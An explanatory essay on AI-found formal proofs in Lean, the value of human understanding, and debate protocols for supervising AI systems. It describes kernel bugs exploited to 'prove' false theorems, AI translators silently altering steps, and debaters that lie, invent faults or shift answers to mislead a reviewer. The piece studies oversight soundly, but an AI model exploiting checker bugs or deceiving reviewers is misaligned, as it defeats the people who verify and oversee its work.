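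Stepanov had to show that certain equations don't have too many solutions. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, and a root that occurs ten times counts as ten. So if every solution of an equation is a root of such a polynomial ten times, the equation has at most ten solutions. Stepanov managed to construct polynomials of low degree that had each solution as a root many times.

Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. Anyone who understands Stepanov's argument knows that this is what's missing and can look for a substitute, as Alpöge and Claude did. A certificate for Stepanov's theorem would not have shown them what to look for.

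This supports the third step of the argument only in part, since Claude did much of the looking. Within ten days of Alpöge's announcement, the company Axiom had extended his method to whole families of other number systems, although its result so far assumes three published theorems. Rubinstein's guide was still an unfinished draft when Alpöge's proof was a few days old, and another mathematician, in a shorter account, still took some steps on trust. AI systems can evidently adapt a method before people have fully understood it. But until people do, they can't adapt it themselves and are poorly placed to judge which extensions are worth having.

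Tao gives a reason to think AI systems need human understanding too. They learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries simplifying and reorganising. If people stopped doing that work, later systems would have less good material to learn from. This argument may not hold for long, since AI systems could learn from one another's certified proofs or do the reorganising themselves.

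### Believing it for oneself

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes what Lean has verified but regards this as "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he recommends Descartes' method of trying to doubt every claim and accepting only those that survive. One of Friedman's examples is that a straight line crosses a circle at most twice. People who try to picture a third crossing soon find that they can't, and this convinces them. Someone who relies on a computer's check accepts the claim without having looked for a counterexample.

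Friedman also borrows an idea from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who refuses to believe the claim unless the prover leaves no choice. In Friedman's view, Lean takes over the sceptic's part. He finds a certificate an unsatisfying substitute for human sceptics. As a student he had to defend his claims against his teachers' challenges, and he thinks mathematicians sharpen their intuitions by questioning their own ideas in the same way.

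In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede acknowledge that mathematicians constantly rely on results from outside their own fields. But they argue that when a proof is intelligible, a mathematician can in principle check it alone, and she then has a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anybody's word.

A mathematician loses less by relying on Lean than the word "authority" suggests, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks on the Riemann proof. People at several institutions have done so, and programs by different authors gave the same answer. A mathematician who studies a 200-page proof in prose has her own grounds for believing the theorem, but she is much more likely to overlook an error than all those programs are. Understanding the proof will let her answer questions about the theorem without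 going back to the machine and recognise when somebody is misapplying it, but it won't make her belief any safer.

### Can something nobody understands be a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede go further and deny that the 17 million lines are a proof in the full sense. By their definition, a proof has to be intelligible and shareable, and it has to give mathematicians insight. They point out that proofs met these requirements for most of history. Formal proof became the ideal because it provides certainty. Now that AI systems produce so many formal proofs, De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians may have to reconsider what they want proofs for.

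Their definition describes past practice well, but it has strange consequences. It casts doubt on the proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians have accepted for decades. Alpöge's code would also become a proof once somebody understood it, even if no line had changed. De Toffoli and Duede could accept both consequences, since they think a proof is partly something that people do with an argument. But the dispute is then about what to call the code. The Riemann hypothesis follows from the standard axioms of mathematics, and other mathematicians can rely on it now. It is clearer to say that the theorem is proved and that nobody has fully explained it yet.

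Similarly, Tao would call a proof "incomplete" if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that nobody should publish a result until its authors show they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. Alpöge's announcement would have failed that test, as he more or less admitted when he promised to do his best to understand the argument and write it up properly.

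The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, also treats proof and understanding as separate matters. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the discovery and formal verification of the proof as a moment of enormous historic significance. But the institute expects reaching "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous, and it is in no hurry. It says the principles behind its rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

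### Truth first, understanding later

Others think the main achievement is discovering that the hypothesis is true, and that the explanation, though valuable, can wait. Torres reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes expected mathematicians to accept the proof once Lean had verified it, even before anyone understood it. Aaronson expects people to need years to extract the ideas.

A theorem that a computer has checked is useful even before anyone can explain why it is true. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime. He had to assume a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis to guarantee that the test never makes a mistake. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised form, so the guarantee now holds without the assumption, and it would hold even if nobody ever understood the proof. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that knowing a theorem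 is true can be valuable in this way.

A certificate also protects people from studying an argument that doesn't work. People who study Alpöge's proof at least know that it does. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician made public a 940-page proof attempt by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. About ninety people and their AI coding agents translated it into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one step that was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself, so the argument assumed what it was supposed to prove. Anyone who had spent months on those 940 pages would have been trying to learn why the theorem is true from an argument that doesn't establish it.

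People may not study the proofs that computers have checked. Tao divides the work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing a clear account, having other mathematicians absorb and accept it, and eventually putting the result in textbooks. By the last stage, the result should have "its right proof rather than its first proof". He calls everything after verification "proof digestion", and expects AI to speed up the early stages far more than the late ones, so unexplained proofs would accumulate. He already sees signs of this on a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It has dozens of AI-generated solutions, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for.

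The Riemann proof attracted several explainers within days because it is the most famous result in mathematics, but an obscure theorem may never attract one. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a result, and more for refereeing and explaining it. Without some such change, the claim that "understanding can follow" will probably hold for only a few celebrated theorems.

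AI systems could write the explanations, and they have drafted most of those for the Riemann proof so far. Tao finds their record mixed. They often spend pages on trivial steps and hurry past the new ideas, as in the text that began by comparing a number with ½. He expects them to improve but worries about prose that is too smooth, because a human author who struggled with a step usually leaves some trace, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn to slow down there. As a young man, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers and covered one with frustrated notes. This taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later looked forward to reading Bourgain's work.

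### Is it only a matter of taste?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that mathematicians want explanations only because they enjoy understanding things, and that an explanation adds no knowledge that a certified result leaves out. Mathematicians encourage this suspicion when they praise proofs for their beauty.

The mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota argued in *The Phenomenology of Mathematical Beauty* (1997) that talk of beauty in mathematics is misleading, because mathematicians who call a piece of mathematics beautiful generally mean that it has enlightened them. They prefer to speak of beauty because enlightenment is vague and comes in degrees, whereas a theorem is either true or not. If Rota is right, mathematicians who want a beautiful proof often want one that helps them understand.

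Understanding why a result is true might also change what people can do, and psychologists have tested something close to this. In *The role of explanation in discovery and generalization* (2010), Joseph Jay Williams and Tania Lombrozo showed people eight robots, four from each of two invented kinds. An obvious pattern in body shape fitted six of the robots, and a less obvious pattern in foot shape fitted all eight. Some participants explained why each robot belonged to its kind, while others described the robots. Those who explained were more likely to discover the pattern that fitted every robot, which they could then use to classify new ones. In two further experiments, explaining also worked better than thinking aloud and better than studying the robots freely.

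So trying to explain helps people to generalise, which suggests that explanation does more than give pleasure. But the experiments used simple robots, so the results may not carry over to number theory. They also don't show that reading somebody else's explanation has the same effect, because the participants came up with their own.

Explaining also had drawbacks. The participants who described the robots remembered more details about them than those who explained. In *The hazards of explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder found that explaining can impair learning when a tempting pattern fits most of the examples but not all. People who were trying to explain kept looking for a broad rule when they needed to learn the individual cases.

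The primes contain this kind of trap. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that the formula for estimating how many primes there are up to a given number is too low infinitely often, at numbers far larger than any for which people have counted the primes. Yet it has been too high in every large case that anyone has counted, by 130 at a million and by about 38,000 at a trillion. There is even a good explanation for this pattern. The formula in effect counts the square of each prime as half a prime, so its estimates should be slightly too high.

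## When is an informal argument good enough without a formal proof?

Once Lean's kernel has accepted a formal proof, nobody has to trust the author. In the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) call the proofs that the kernel checks "untrusted", and it makes no difference whether a proof came from a careful mathematician or from an AI system rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted.

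The checking software can have faults too. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known statement about whole numbers, produced with help from AI. It exploited a bug in Lean's proof-checking kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after his report, according to their own account in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Release notes from Lean (2026) add that nanoda, a separate checking program, didn't have this bug. But Kumar had shown that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

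Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another fault, which the software-security company found while using an AI model to review code. Lean lets a proof run compiled code and accept the result as an extra axiom. When asked to extract a single character from an extremely distant position in a piece of text, the compiled code returned the whole text, while Lean's own definition returned nothing. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The fault was not in the kernel, and anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen the extra one. Rute (2025), writing on Lean's discussion forum, reckons that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

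Such bugs are rare, and people can guard against them by listing the axioms and running several independent checkers, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. These checks leave very little doubt that the statement in the file follows from the axioms, though it may still be very uncertain whether it is the statement people wanted.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

In Lean, any number divided by zero is zero. Kevin Buzzard mentioned this in a forum thread that Stanescu (2020) had started about a similar convention. Division in Lean has to return a number for every input, and zero is a convenient choice. Buzzard's standard example, in a thread from the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), is the rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, which under this convention can be used without checking that c isn't zero. Wayne points out in *divide by zero* that many proof assistants do the same, and that it causes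 no contradiction.

A formal proof can still mislead people if the rule it uses is badly written. Suppose a company requires a new machine's failures divided by its tests to be below 0.01. Someone writes this rule in Lean and asks an AI system to prove that a certain machine satisfies it. If nobody has ever tested the machine, it has had 0 failures in 0 tests, and in Lean 0/0 is 0, which is below 0.01. The proof is correct, and the untested machine passes. The company can fix the rule by also requiring at least 1,000 tests, but somebody has to notice the problem first, because Lean's kernel will accept a correct proof about either version.

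A two-line rule is easy to read carefully, but the definitions behind a statement in research mathematics can be very long. Xena reports that one attempt to state the Hodge conjecture in Lean, without proving anything, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The post's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases that belong to no general family.

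According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is the right one is that Axiom's code proves it. This is good evidence because if somebody had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition that was too broad could let extra groups onto the list, making the theorem true but weaker than intended. Avigad and colleagues favour formalising mathematics on a large scale, but they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible, and think a careless effort would probably do lasting damage.

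### Questions that have no formal statement

Mathematicians can at least expect to agree on a formal statement eventually, but people who oversee AI systems mostly ask questions outside mathematics, such as whether a plan is safe.

Suppose an AI system has designed emergency braking software for a train, and argues that the train will always stop before hitting anything on the track. Its outline has four subclaims:

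1. The sensor detects any obstacle at least 500 metres ahead.
2. The software applies the brakes within 0.2 seconds of detection.
3. The train never goes faster than 30 metres per second.
4. The brakes reduce the train's speed by at least 1 metre per second every second.

The train travels at most 6 metres before the brakes come on. It then needs 30²/(2 × 1) = 450 metres to stop, so it stops within 456 metres, with 44 metres to spare. A proof assistant can check this calculation. Given some assumptions about the hardware, it can also check a proof of the second subclaim, which is about what a computer program does.

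The fourth subclaim is about steel wheels on steel rails. If the rails are wet and the brakes slow the train by only 0.8 metres per second every second, the train needs about 569 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. Someone could add the fourth subclaim to the formal proof as an assumption, and the kernel would accept it even if it were false on wet rails. Somebody has to test the brakes, and somebody else has to decide whether the tests covered enough wet days.

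Other questions stay open even when people agree on the facts. Two people can agree about every sentence in a report on a strike but disagree about whether the report is fair, because one thinks it gives the employer too much space. A formal definition of fairness wouldn't settle this, because people would then argue about the definition.

Research on debate has the same gap between mathematics and the world. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced a Lean proof of a theorem about one form of debate. If a claim is true and a debater defends it honestly, the reviewer accepts it with a probability of at least 3/5, whatever the opponent does. If the claim is false and a debater honestly opposes it, the reviewer rejects it with a probability of at least 3/5. When Buzzard asked about the number, Irving explained that it only matters that it is more than a half.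 People could then hold the debate many times and go with the majority. If each of 101 independent debates has a 3/5 chance of reaching the right verdict, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

The Lean proof leaves no serious doubt about the mathematics. But the theorem models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers each question with fixed probabilities, and Lean can't check whether people behave this way. A reviewer with a mistaken belief about medicine would apply it in all 101 debates, and the majority verdict would be no better than a single one. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to watch people judge debates. Irving called the theorem fairly simple and the paper behind it "just a baby step".

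### A sketch that somebody could formalise

Formal proof covers so little of what people need to know that they have to decide when an informal argument justifies belief. Mathematicians have the best-developed answer. Saunders Mac Lane wrote in 1986 that a proof, in practice, is a sketch detailed enough that translating it into a formal proof would be routine. Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, calls this the standard view and considers it almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians today.

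Hamami works out what the view has to mean by starting with how a reader checks a proof. The traditional proof that √2 is irrational goes straight from "a² is even" to "a is even". An experienced reader accepts this at once, but a student may need to fill in the reason, that an odd number times itself is odd. Hamami thinks an author may leave a gap like this as long as readers in the field all know the kind of reasoning that fills it and can fill it in a reasonable time. If the missing step would take a typical reader several days, the proof isn't rigorous. Readers keep breaking steps into smaller ones until they reach steps that match rules they learned in their training.

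Hamami then takes "routine" literally, to mean that an algorithm could do the translation. So the standard view makes the substantial claim that an algorithm could turn any argument that passes the readers' test into a formal proof. Hamami accepts that evidence could count against this. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem until Percy Heawood found a fatal error in 1890. No algorithm could have translated Kempe's proof faithfully into a valid formal one, so a defender of the standard view has to say that readers misapplied their own test for eleven years.

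Avigad, who defends the standard view, asks how mathematicians are right as often as they are. One wrong symbol ruins a formal proof, and a reader who judged each step correctly 99.9% of the time would still have a 63% chance of misjudging at least one step in a 1,000-step proof. Avigad's answer is that good informal proofs can survive small mistakes. He compares reading a proof to reading *Pride and Prejudice*, after which people can talk reliably about the characters and their motives, but not about how many times the letter "p" occurs.

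He recommends keeping the critical information in such proofs small and separate from the routine parts, arranging the argument so that mistakes show up, and supporting important points in more than one way. Dividing a proof into parts that people can check separately and reuse also helps.

There is good evidence that a proof's plan can be sound even when one of its steps is wrong. A referee found a gap in Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it the following year with most of the plan intact. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) discusses other flawed proofs that mathematicians could correct because the plan was robust enough. It also discusses accepted proofs that turned out to be fundamentally wrong, so a convincing plan does not guarantee a sound argument.

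### What AI translation shows about rigour

Until recently nobody could test the claim about routine translation, because so few formal proofs existed. In 2026 AI systems started translating mathematics on a large scale. Hales lists 130,000 lines of formal topology, produced from a textbook in two weeks in January, and a Meta project that had formalised much of 26 textbooks by May. This seems to strongly support the standard view, since machines can now do what Mac Lane said was possible.

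But the work was hardly routine in Hamami's sense. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that John von Neumann expected low-skilled workers to program early computers, because turning informal instructions into machine code seemed purely mechanical. Software companies ended up employing many highly skilled people to do it. Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, also knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article whose proofs strictly met the formal definition.

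When an AI system that is good at finding proofs translates an informal argument into a formal one, it can replace a bad step with a good one of its own without flagging the change. A successful translation then shows that the theorem is true, but not whether the original argument was rigorous. A failed translation can be more informative, as it was for Masullo's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis.

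The philosopher Brendan Larvor, in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, doubts that informal proofs are formal proofs in disguise. One of his examples is the theorem that for any two potatoes, there is a closed loop of the same size and shape on both skins. The proof is to imagine pushing one potato into the other as if they could pass through each other. The line where the skins meet lies on both of them, so it is the loop. Mathematicians could translate this into formal geometry with some effort, but Larvor thinks a reader who finds it convincing has been thinking about the surfaces of potatoes rather than processing abbreviated symbols.

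Larvor also notices that Avigad's strategies never mention formal proofs. They would be good advice for a lawyer or a historian too, and they can make an argument about trains more reliable even if nobody could ever formalise it. But Larvor admits that such general advice can't explain why mathematics is as reliable as it is, so lawyers who follow it shouldn't expect to be right as often as mathematicians.

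### A sceptic who may challenge any step

Formal proofs have a much smaller role in Dutilh Novaes's account of proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2021), the sceptic may refuse to grant a premise, ask why a step follows, or produce a counterexample. If asked why, the prover has to break the step into smaller ones. A written proof is the prover's half of this conversation, with answers to the questions a reader is likely to ask.

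This explains how much detail a proof needs, which the standard view leaves rather vague. A proof for students needs more detail than a proof for specialists, because students would ask more questions. A formal proof is for a sceptic who demands a reason for everything and never stops asking. Most sceptics stop much earlier, and what they challenge depends on what they already know and where they expect problems.

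On this account, how far we can trust an informal argument depends on how well sceptics have questioned it. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's argument for eleven years because nobody asked the question that would have exposed its flaw. The sceptic's motives also matter. Dutilh Novaes thinks the two sides compete over each step but cooperate overall, since both want the proof to be clear and correct. In a debate between AI systems, training rewards the opponent for winning, so the opponent may look harder for real faults than a friendly colleague would, but it may also invent faults.

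Tanswell's pluralism includes both accounts, as well as the views that proofs are recipes that guide the reader's actions and that rigour is an intellectual virtue of the person who writes the proof. Each account fits some proofs better than others. The potato proof is practically a recipe, since readers have to do the pushing in their heads. For a person judging an AI system's argument, the accounts are not equally useful. She can ask for formal proofs of the parts that allow them and question the rest. She can't rely much on the author's virtue, because training for approval would produce polished, careful-looking prose anyway.

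### Many readers and many manuscripts

Few mathematicians have questioned every step of the theorems they use. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process, in which they read a proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use the result in their own work. A false theorem is likely to cause problems during this process. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that formal proofs about computer programs would earn the same trust, because nobody would want to read them.

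That doubt is less convincing now. Lean's community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, although nobody had read all of it. But people still rely on the social process for informal arguments. That process needs time and willing readers, and an argument that an AI system wrote this morning has had neither.

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), they reported progress on 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours because of a sign error. Xena reports that around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but that the three withdrawn ones did not.

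About 400 manuscripts had no Lean code, so the withdrawals amount to less than 1% of those. This is a poor estimate of how many are wrong, because it counts only errors found within one day, and some of the other manuscripts may contain errors that nobody has looked for. Still, it shows that experts couldn't dismiss most of the unchecked manuscripts at a glance, which arguably makes any remaining errors more troublesome.

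Lean code didn't always confirm a paper's main result either. Of the 290 theorems that Xena counts as having Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have believed that a computer had confirmed the whole paper.

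The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, through it, a construction that two other manuscripts used. A sign error is a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse, as when somebody rewrites −(a − b) as −a − b. A reader of the outlines alone would have had little chance of noticing it, because outlines rarely include that much detail. Once somebody points to the line, though, a specialist can usually confirm such a mistake far more quickly than they could have found it.

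### What makes an outline worth questioning

An informal argument is good enough to believe when someone able and motivated to find a fault in it has had a fair chance to do so and failed. How thorough the search should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so an argument about brakes needs a more thorough search than one about where to go on holiday. An outline gives a sceptic a fair chance only under certain conditions, which the train example illustrates.

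Together, the subclaims have to establish the conclusion, and the reviewer has to be able to judge for herself whether they do. In the train example, all four subclaims could be true and the train could still crash, because the obstacle might be another train coming the other way, and then 44 metres to spare would not be enough. A reviewer who questioned the subclaims one at a time would never discover this, however well she did it. So a sceptic must be free to attack the step from the subclaims to the conclusion as well as the subclaims themselves.

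People also have to settle what the words mean before the questions start. The sensor is supposed to detect "any obstacle", which could mean a car, a fallen branch or a dog. If the AI system can choose the meaning afterwards, it can answer a question about branches with test results for cars. The company that divided failures by tests had the same kind of problem, even though its rule was exact.

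Each subclaim must lead to something the reviewer can check. Hamami's two conditions for gaps apply here with small changes. The reviewer needs the background knowledge to follow each answer, and she must be able to reach the checkable evidence in the time she has. If she asks about the brakes, the AI system might refer her to a series of tests, then to the tests on wet rails, then to one page of measurements, which she can read. If the last answer is instead an assurance that the engineering is sound, she has learned nothing from her questions.

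The outline should also show which assumptions its parts share, because two lines of support are worth much less if they rest on the same one. Suppose the engineers tested the sensor and the brakes during the same dry week. The first and fourth subclaims look independent, but both could fail in rain, much as one wrong sign invalidated three manuscripts.

Finally, the reviewer needs to know how wrong each subclaim could be before the conclusion fails. If the software took a full second to apply the brakes, five times longer than promised, the train would need 480 metres and would still stop in time. If the brakes were only 10% weaker than promised, it would need 506 metres and would hit the obstacle. The AI system can support only the subclaim about the software's reaction time with a formal proof, and that subclaim has the most room for error, so a reviewer with only an hour should ask about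 the brakes.

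## How does a debate let a reviewer test an outline by checking a small part of it?

A reviewer can work out which of four subclaims about a train to question, but she can't do that with a thousand subclaims, so in a debate an opposing AI system chooses for her. It has a reason to choose well, because the two systems are competing for her verdict. If it sends her to a sound part of a false argument, she will confirm that part and rule for the other side.

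### One statement out of a thousand

Suppose an AI system, the proposer, has written an update for a shopping app and claims that the update never exposes private data. The code is far too long for the reviewer to read. A second AI system, the challenger, has studied the code and disputes the claim. The debate then goes as follows:

1. The proposer gives an outline with ten subclaims, one for each component of the app that handles personal data.
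2. The challenger picks the subclaim that crash reports never contain private data.
3. The proposer supports this subclaim with ten narrower ones, one for each field in a crash report. The challenger picks the field for error messages.
4. The proposer splits again, into the ten places in the code that write error messages. The challenger picks the statement "When a payment fails, the message contains only an error code."
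5. The reviewer reads that line of code, sees that it adds the customer's email address to the message, and rules for the challenger.

Three rounds of splitting each statement into ten give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 final statements, and the proposer might have had to defend any of them. The reviewer saw 30 statements and judged one final statement. If she had instead picked one of the 1,000 at random, and only one was false, she would have had a 0.1% chance of finding it.

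As in the train example, she also has to be satisfied that each set of subclaims would establish the claim above it. In the protocol of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, everyone agrees in advance on a simple rule for combining subclaims, and a proposer whose split breaks the rule loses immediately. In this example, the rule is that a claim holds if all ten of its subclaims hold.

The debate follows a single path, so the proposer can't answer the objection about the email address by pointing out that the other nine components are safe. In the 2018 OpenAI paper that introduced debate, a debater who switches to a different argument admits defeat. The system that recommended Alaska for a holiday loses if it answers an objection by proposing Hawaii instead. The paper compares debate to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on a vast tree of possible continuations, but one game between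 two strong players is good evidence about which move is best, and even a novice can count the score at the end.

### Why the honest side wins

If the claim about the update is false, the proposer can choose which of the ten subclaims are false, but at least one must be, because ten true subclaims would make the claim true. The same holds each time a false subclaim is split further. A challenger who picks a false subclaim each time therefore reaches a false final statement, which the reviewer rejects.

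If the claim is true, an honest proposer can offer true subclaims at every level. All 1,000 final statements are then true, and the reviewer will confirm whichever one the challenger leads her to. So inventing a fault doesn't help the challenger.

The honest side can therefore always win, and a system trained to win debates does best by making claims it can defend truthfully. In their 2018 paper, Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei summed this up by claiming that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie, but they added that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. The argument above assumes that the challenger knows which subclaim is false, and knowing this may be the hardest part of the procedure.

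### From certificates to games

Irving, Christiano and Amodei used complexity theory to work out how hard a question such a debate could settle. They modelled the reviewer as a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

If such a reviewer judges one AI system's answer directly, she can settle the questions in a class called NP. These are yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate she can check in polynomial time. For example, if the question is whether a logical formula can be satisfied, the certificate is an assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables that satisfies it. But an AI system that claims no such assignment exists has no obvious short certificate for that claim. In a debate, the reviewer can wait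 for the challenger to produce an assignment that works, and accept the claim if a capable challenger can't.

Longer debates reach further. If each side makes one statement, the proposer can win on question q exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

In words, there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the reviewer's verdict H is in the proposer's favour. Each further round adds another "there is" and another "for every". The 2018 paper's main theorem is that optimal debaters can settle every question in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew how to turn any such question into a game with polynomially many moves, which the debaters then play.

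For example, suppose the proposer claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are actually 78,498. The reviewer asks how many of them are below 500,000. The true counts are 41,538 for the lower half and 36,960 for the upper half. Since the proposer's total is too high by one, its count for at least one half must be too high too. The challenger points to that half, the proposer splits its count between two quarters, and so on. After 20 halvings, a single number is left, which the proposer counts as prime although it isn't. The reviewer only has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that number is prime. For the primes below a trillion, the debate would take 40 halvings.

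Irving, Christiano and Amodei described these results only as analogies, and didn't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* goes further, arguing that computing power probably won't be AI systems' main advantage over people. Even a superhuman system is a physical computer and is unlikely to solve the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. It probably does better than people because it has learned facts about the world that they haven't. So the theorem matters mostly because it implies that the reviewer's limited computing power doesn't have to limit what she can supervise.

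### Honest debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the software example, an honest challenger has to examine at most 1,000 final statements, but after twenty splits there would be 10²⁰. With realistic limits on both sides, a liar might have the advantage. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) tried to design debates in which the honest side needs only moderate computing power, even if the liar has no limit. They call these debates doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the reviewer do limited work.

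They consider tasks that people could, in principle, check completely by following written instructions for T steps, some of which ask for a human judgement. The basic protocol has one round:

1. The proposer writes out all T steps, predicting what a person would say wherever the instructions ask for a judgement.
2. The challenger names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The reviewer reads that step and the earlier ones it relies on, and decides whether it is right, using at most one human judgement.

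The theorem covers every yes-or-no question that such instructions can decide. If each request for a judgement is at most l symbols long, then:

- the honest side always wins, and its work is O(T log T);
- the reviewer's work is O(l log T);
- the number of human judgements is O(1).

The O means constant factors are ignored, so O(1) is a number that doesn't grow with T. For a task of a million steps, log T is about 20. The honest side then does roughly 20 times the work of carrying out the task, again ignoring constants, and a person answers one question.

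In the software example, the proposer would write down its predictions for all 1,000 final statements at once, and the challenger might name number 472. The reviewer then has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly how much the reviewer must read when the computation is made of simple logic gates, each with two inputs. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger names a gate where the output is wrong. The reviewer reads the gate's number, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits, 20 for the number and 3 for the values. The paper also proves that for essentially every question a debate can settle, the reviewer only has to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

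These counts measure how much the reviewer reads, but not how hard it is to judge whether a statement is right. If statement 472 were about a patient's diagnosis, a doctor might need a week to decide.

The proposer can also devise its own plan or solution without instructions from a person, write an argument for it, and defend that argument in the same way. The theorem still applies as long as careful people with enough time could have checked the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this result, explains that this condition is demanding because an AI system may reach its answer quickly with shortcuts that no person can judge, while the version that people could check is far longer. If the AI system takes 10,000 steps and the checkable version takes the square of that, the honest side has to write out 100 million steps. Debaters could try to save work by expanding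 only the disputed parts, but then both might know that some subclaim is false without knowing which.

In training, people judge the disputed steps, and the debaters learn to predict those judgements. When the system is in use, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors would still run the debate, but without human judges, and would trust the proposer's answer unless the challenger found a fault.

### Questioning a copy with no memory of the debate

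If the reviewer reads only one step, the proposer might change what it says about the other steps as the debate goes on. Suppose statement 472 is that the payments component puts nothing in a crash report without the login component's approval. Whether this keeps customers' data safe depends on what the login component approves. A proposer that remembers the debate could describe the login component as strict when defending this statement, and as lenient when the challenger complains that customers can't log in.

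Cross-examination prevents this. The reviewer or the challenger puts the question about the login component to a separate copy of the proposer, whose input doesn't include the debate, so it can't tailor its answer to help the proposer's case. This is easy with a language model, because the questioner only has to delete the earlier messages before asking. The copies could still all give the same false story, but then the false step stays in one place, where an honest challenger can find it and point it out.

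A written record of all T steps can replace cross-examination if nobody can change it, and the theorem allows the reviewer to look up any part of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also give a protocol without cross-examination, which works like the prime-counting debate. The proposer describes the complete state of the work at the halfway point, the challenger says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. A million steps take 20 rounds, and the honest side's work is still O(T log T). But the reviewer has to read a complete description of the state in each round, so her work grows with the amount of memory the task needs.

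Cross-examination came out of work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, according to Barnes, Christiano and colleagues in *Writeup*. When the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination takes debate beyond PSPACE to the class NEXP, which includes questions whose certificates are exponentially long. Nobody could read such a certificate, but if separate copies of a debater have to answer questions about separate parts of it, the debater in effect commits to all of it.

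### Reviewers who don't always give the same answer

The theorem above assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. But people disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved another version in which each question gets "yes" with some fixed probability. This version, which gives a 3/5 chance of a right verdict, is the one Irving checked in Lean.

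One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Suppose the proposer leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find such a flaw in it. If the challenger disputes this prediction, human raters judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. If the challenger doesn't object, the two debaters jointly pick a random number to decide whether the study counts as flawed, so neither can choose the outcome.

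This version needs O(K²) human judgements, where K measures how much small changes in people's answers can change the final result. If every probability shifts by at most 1 percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" can shift by at most K percentage points. The method therefore saves effort only when K is well below the square root of T.

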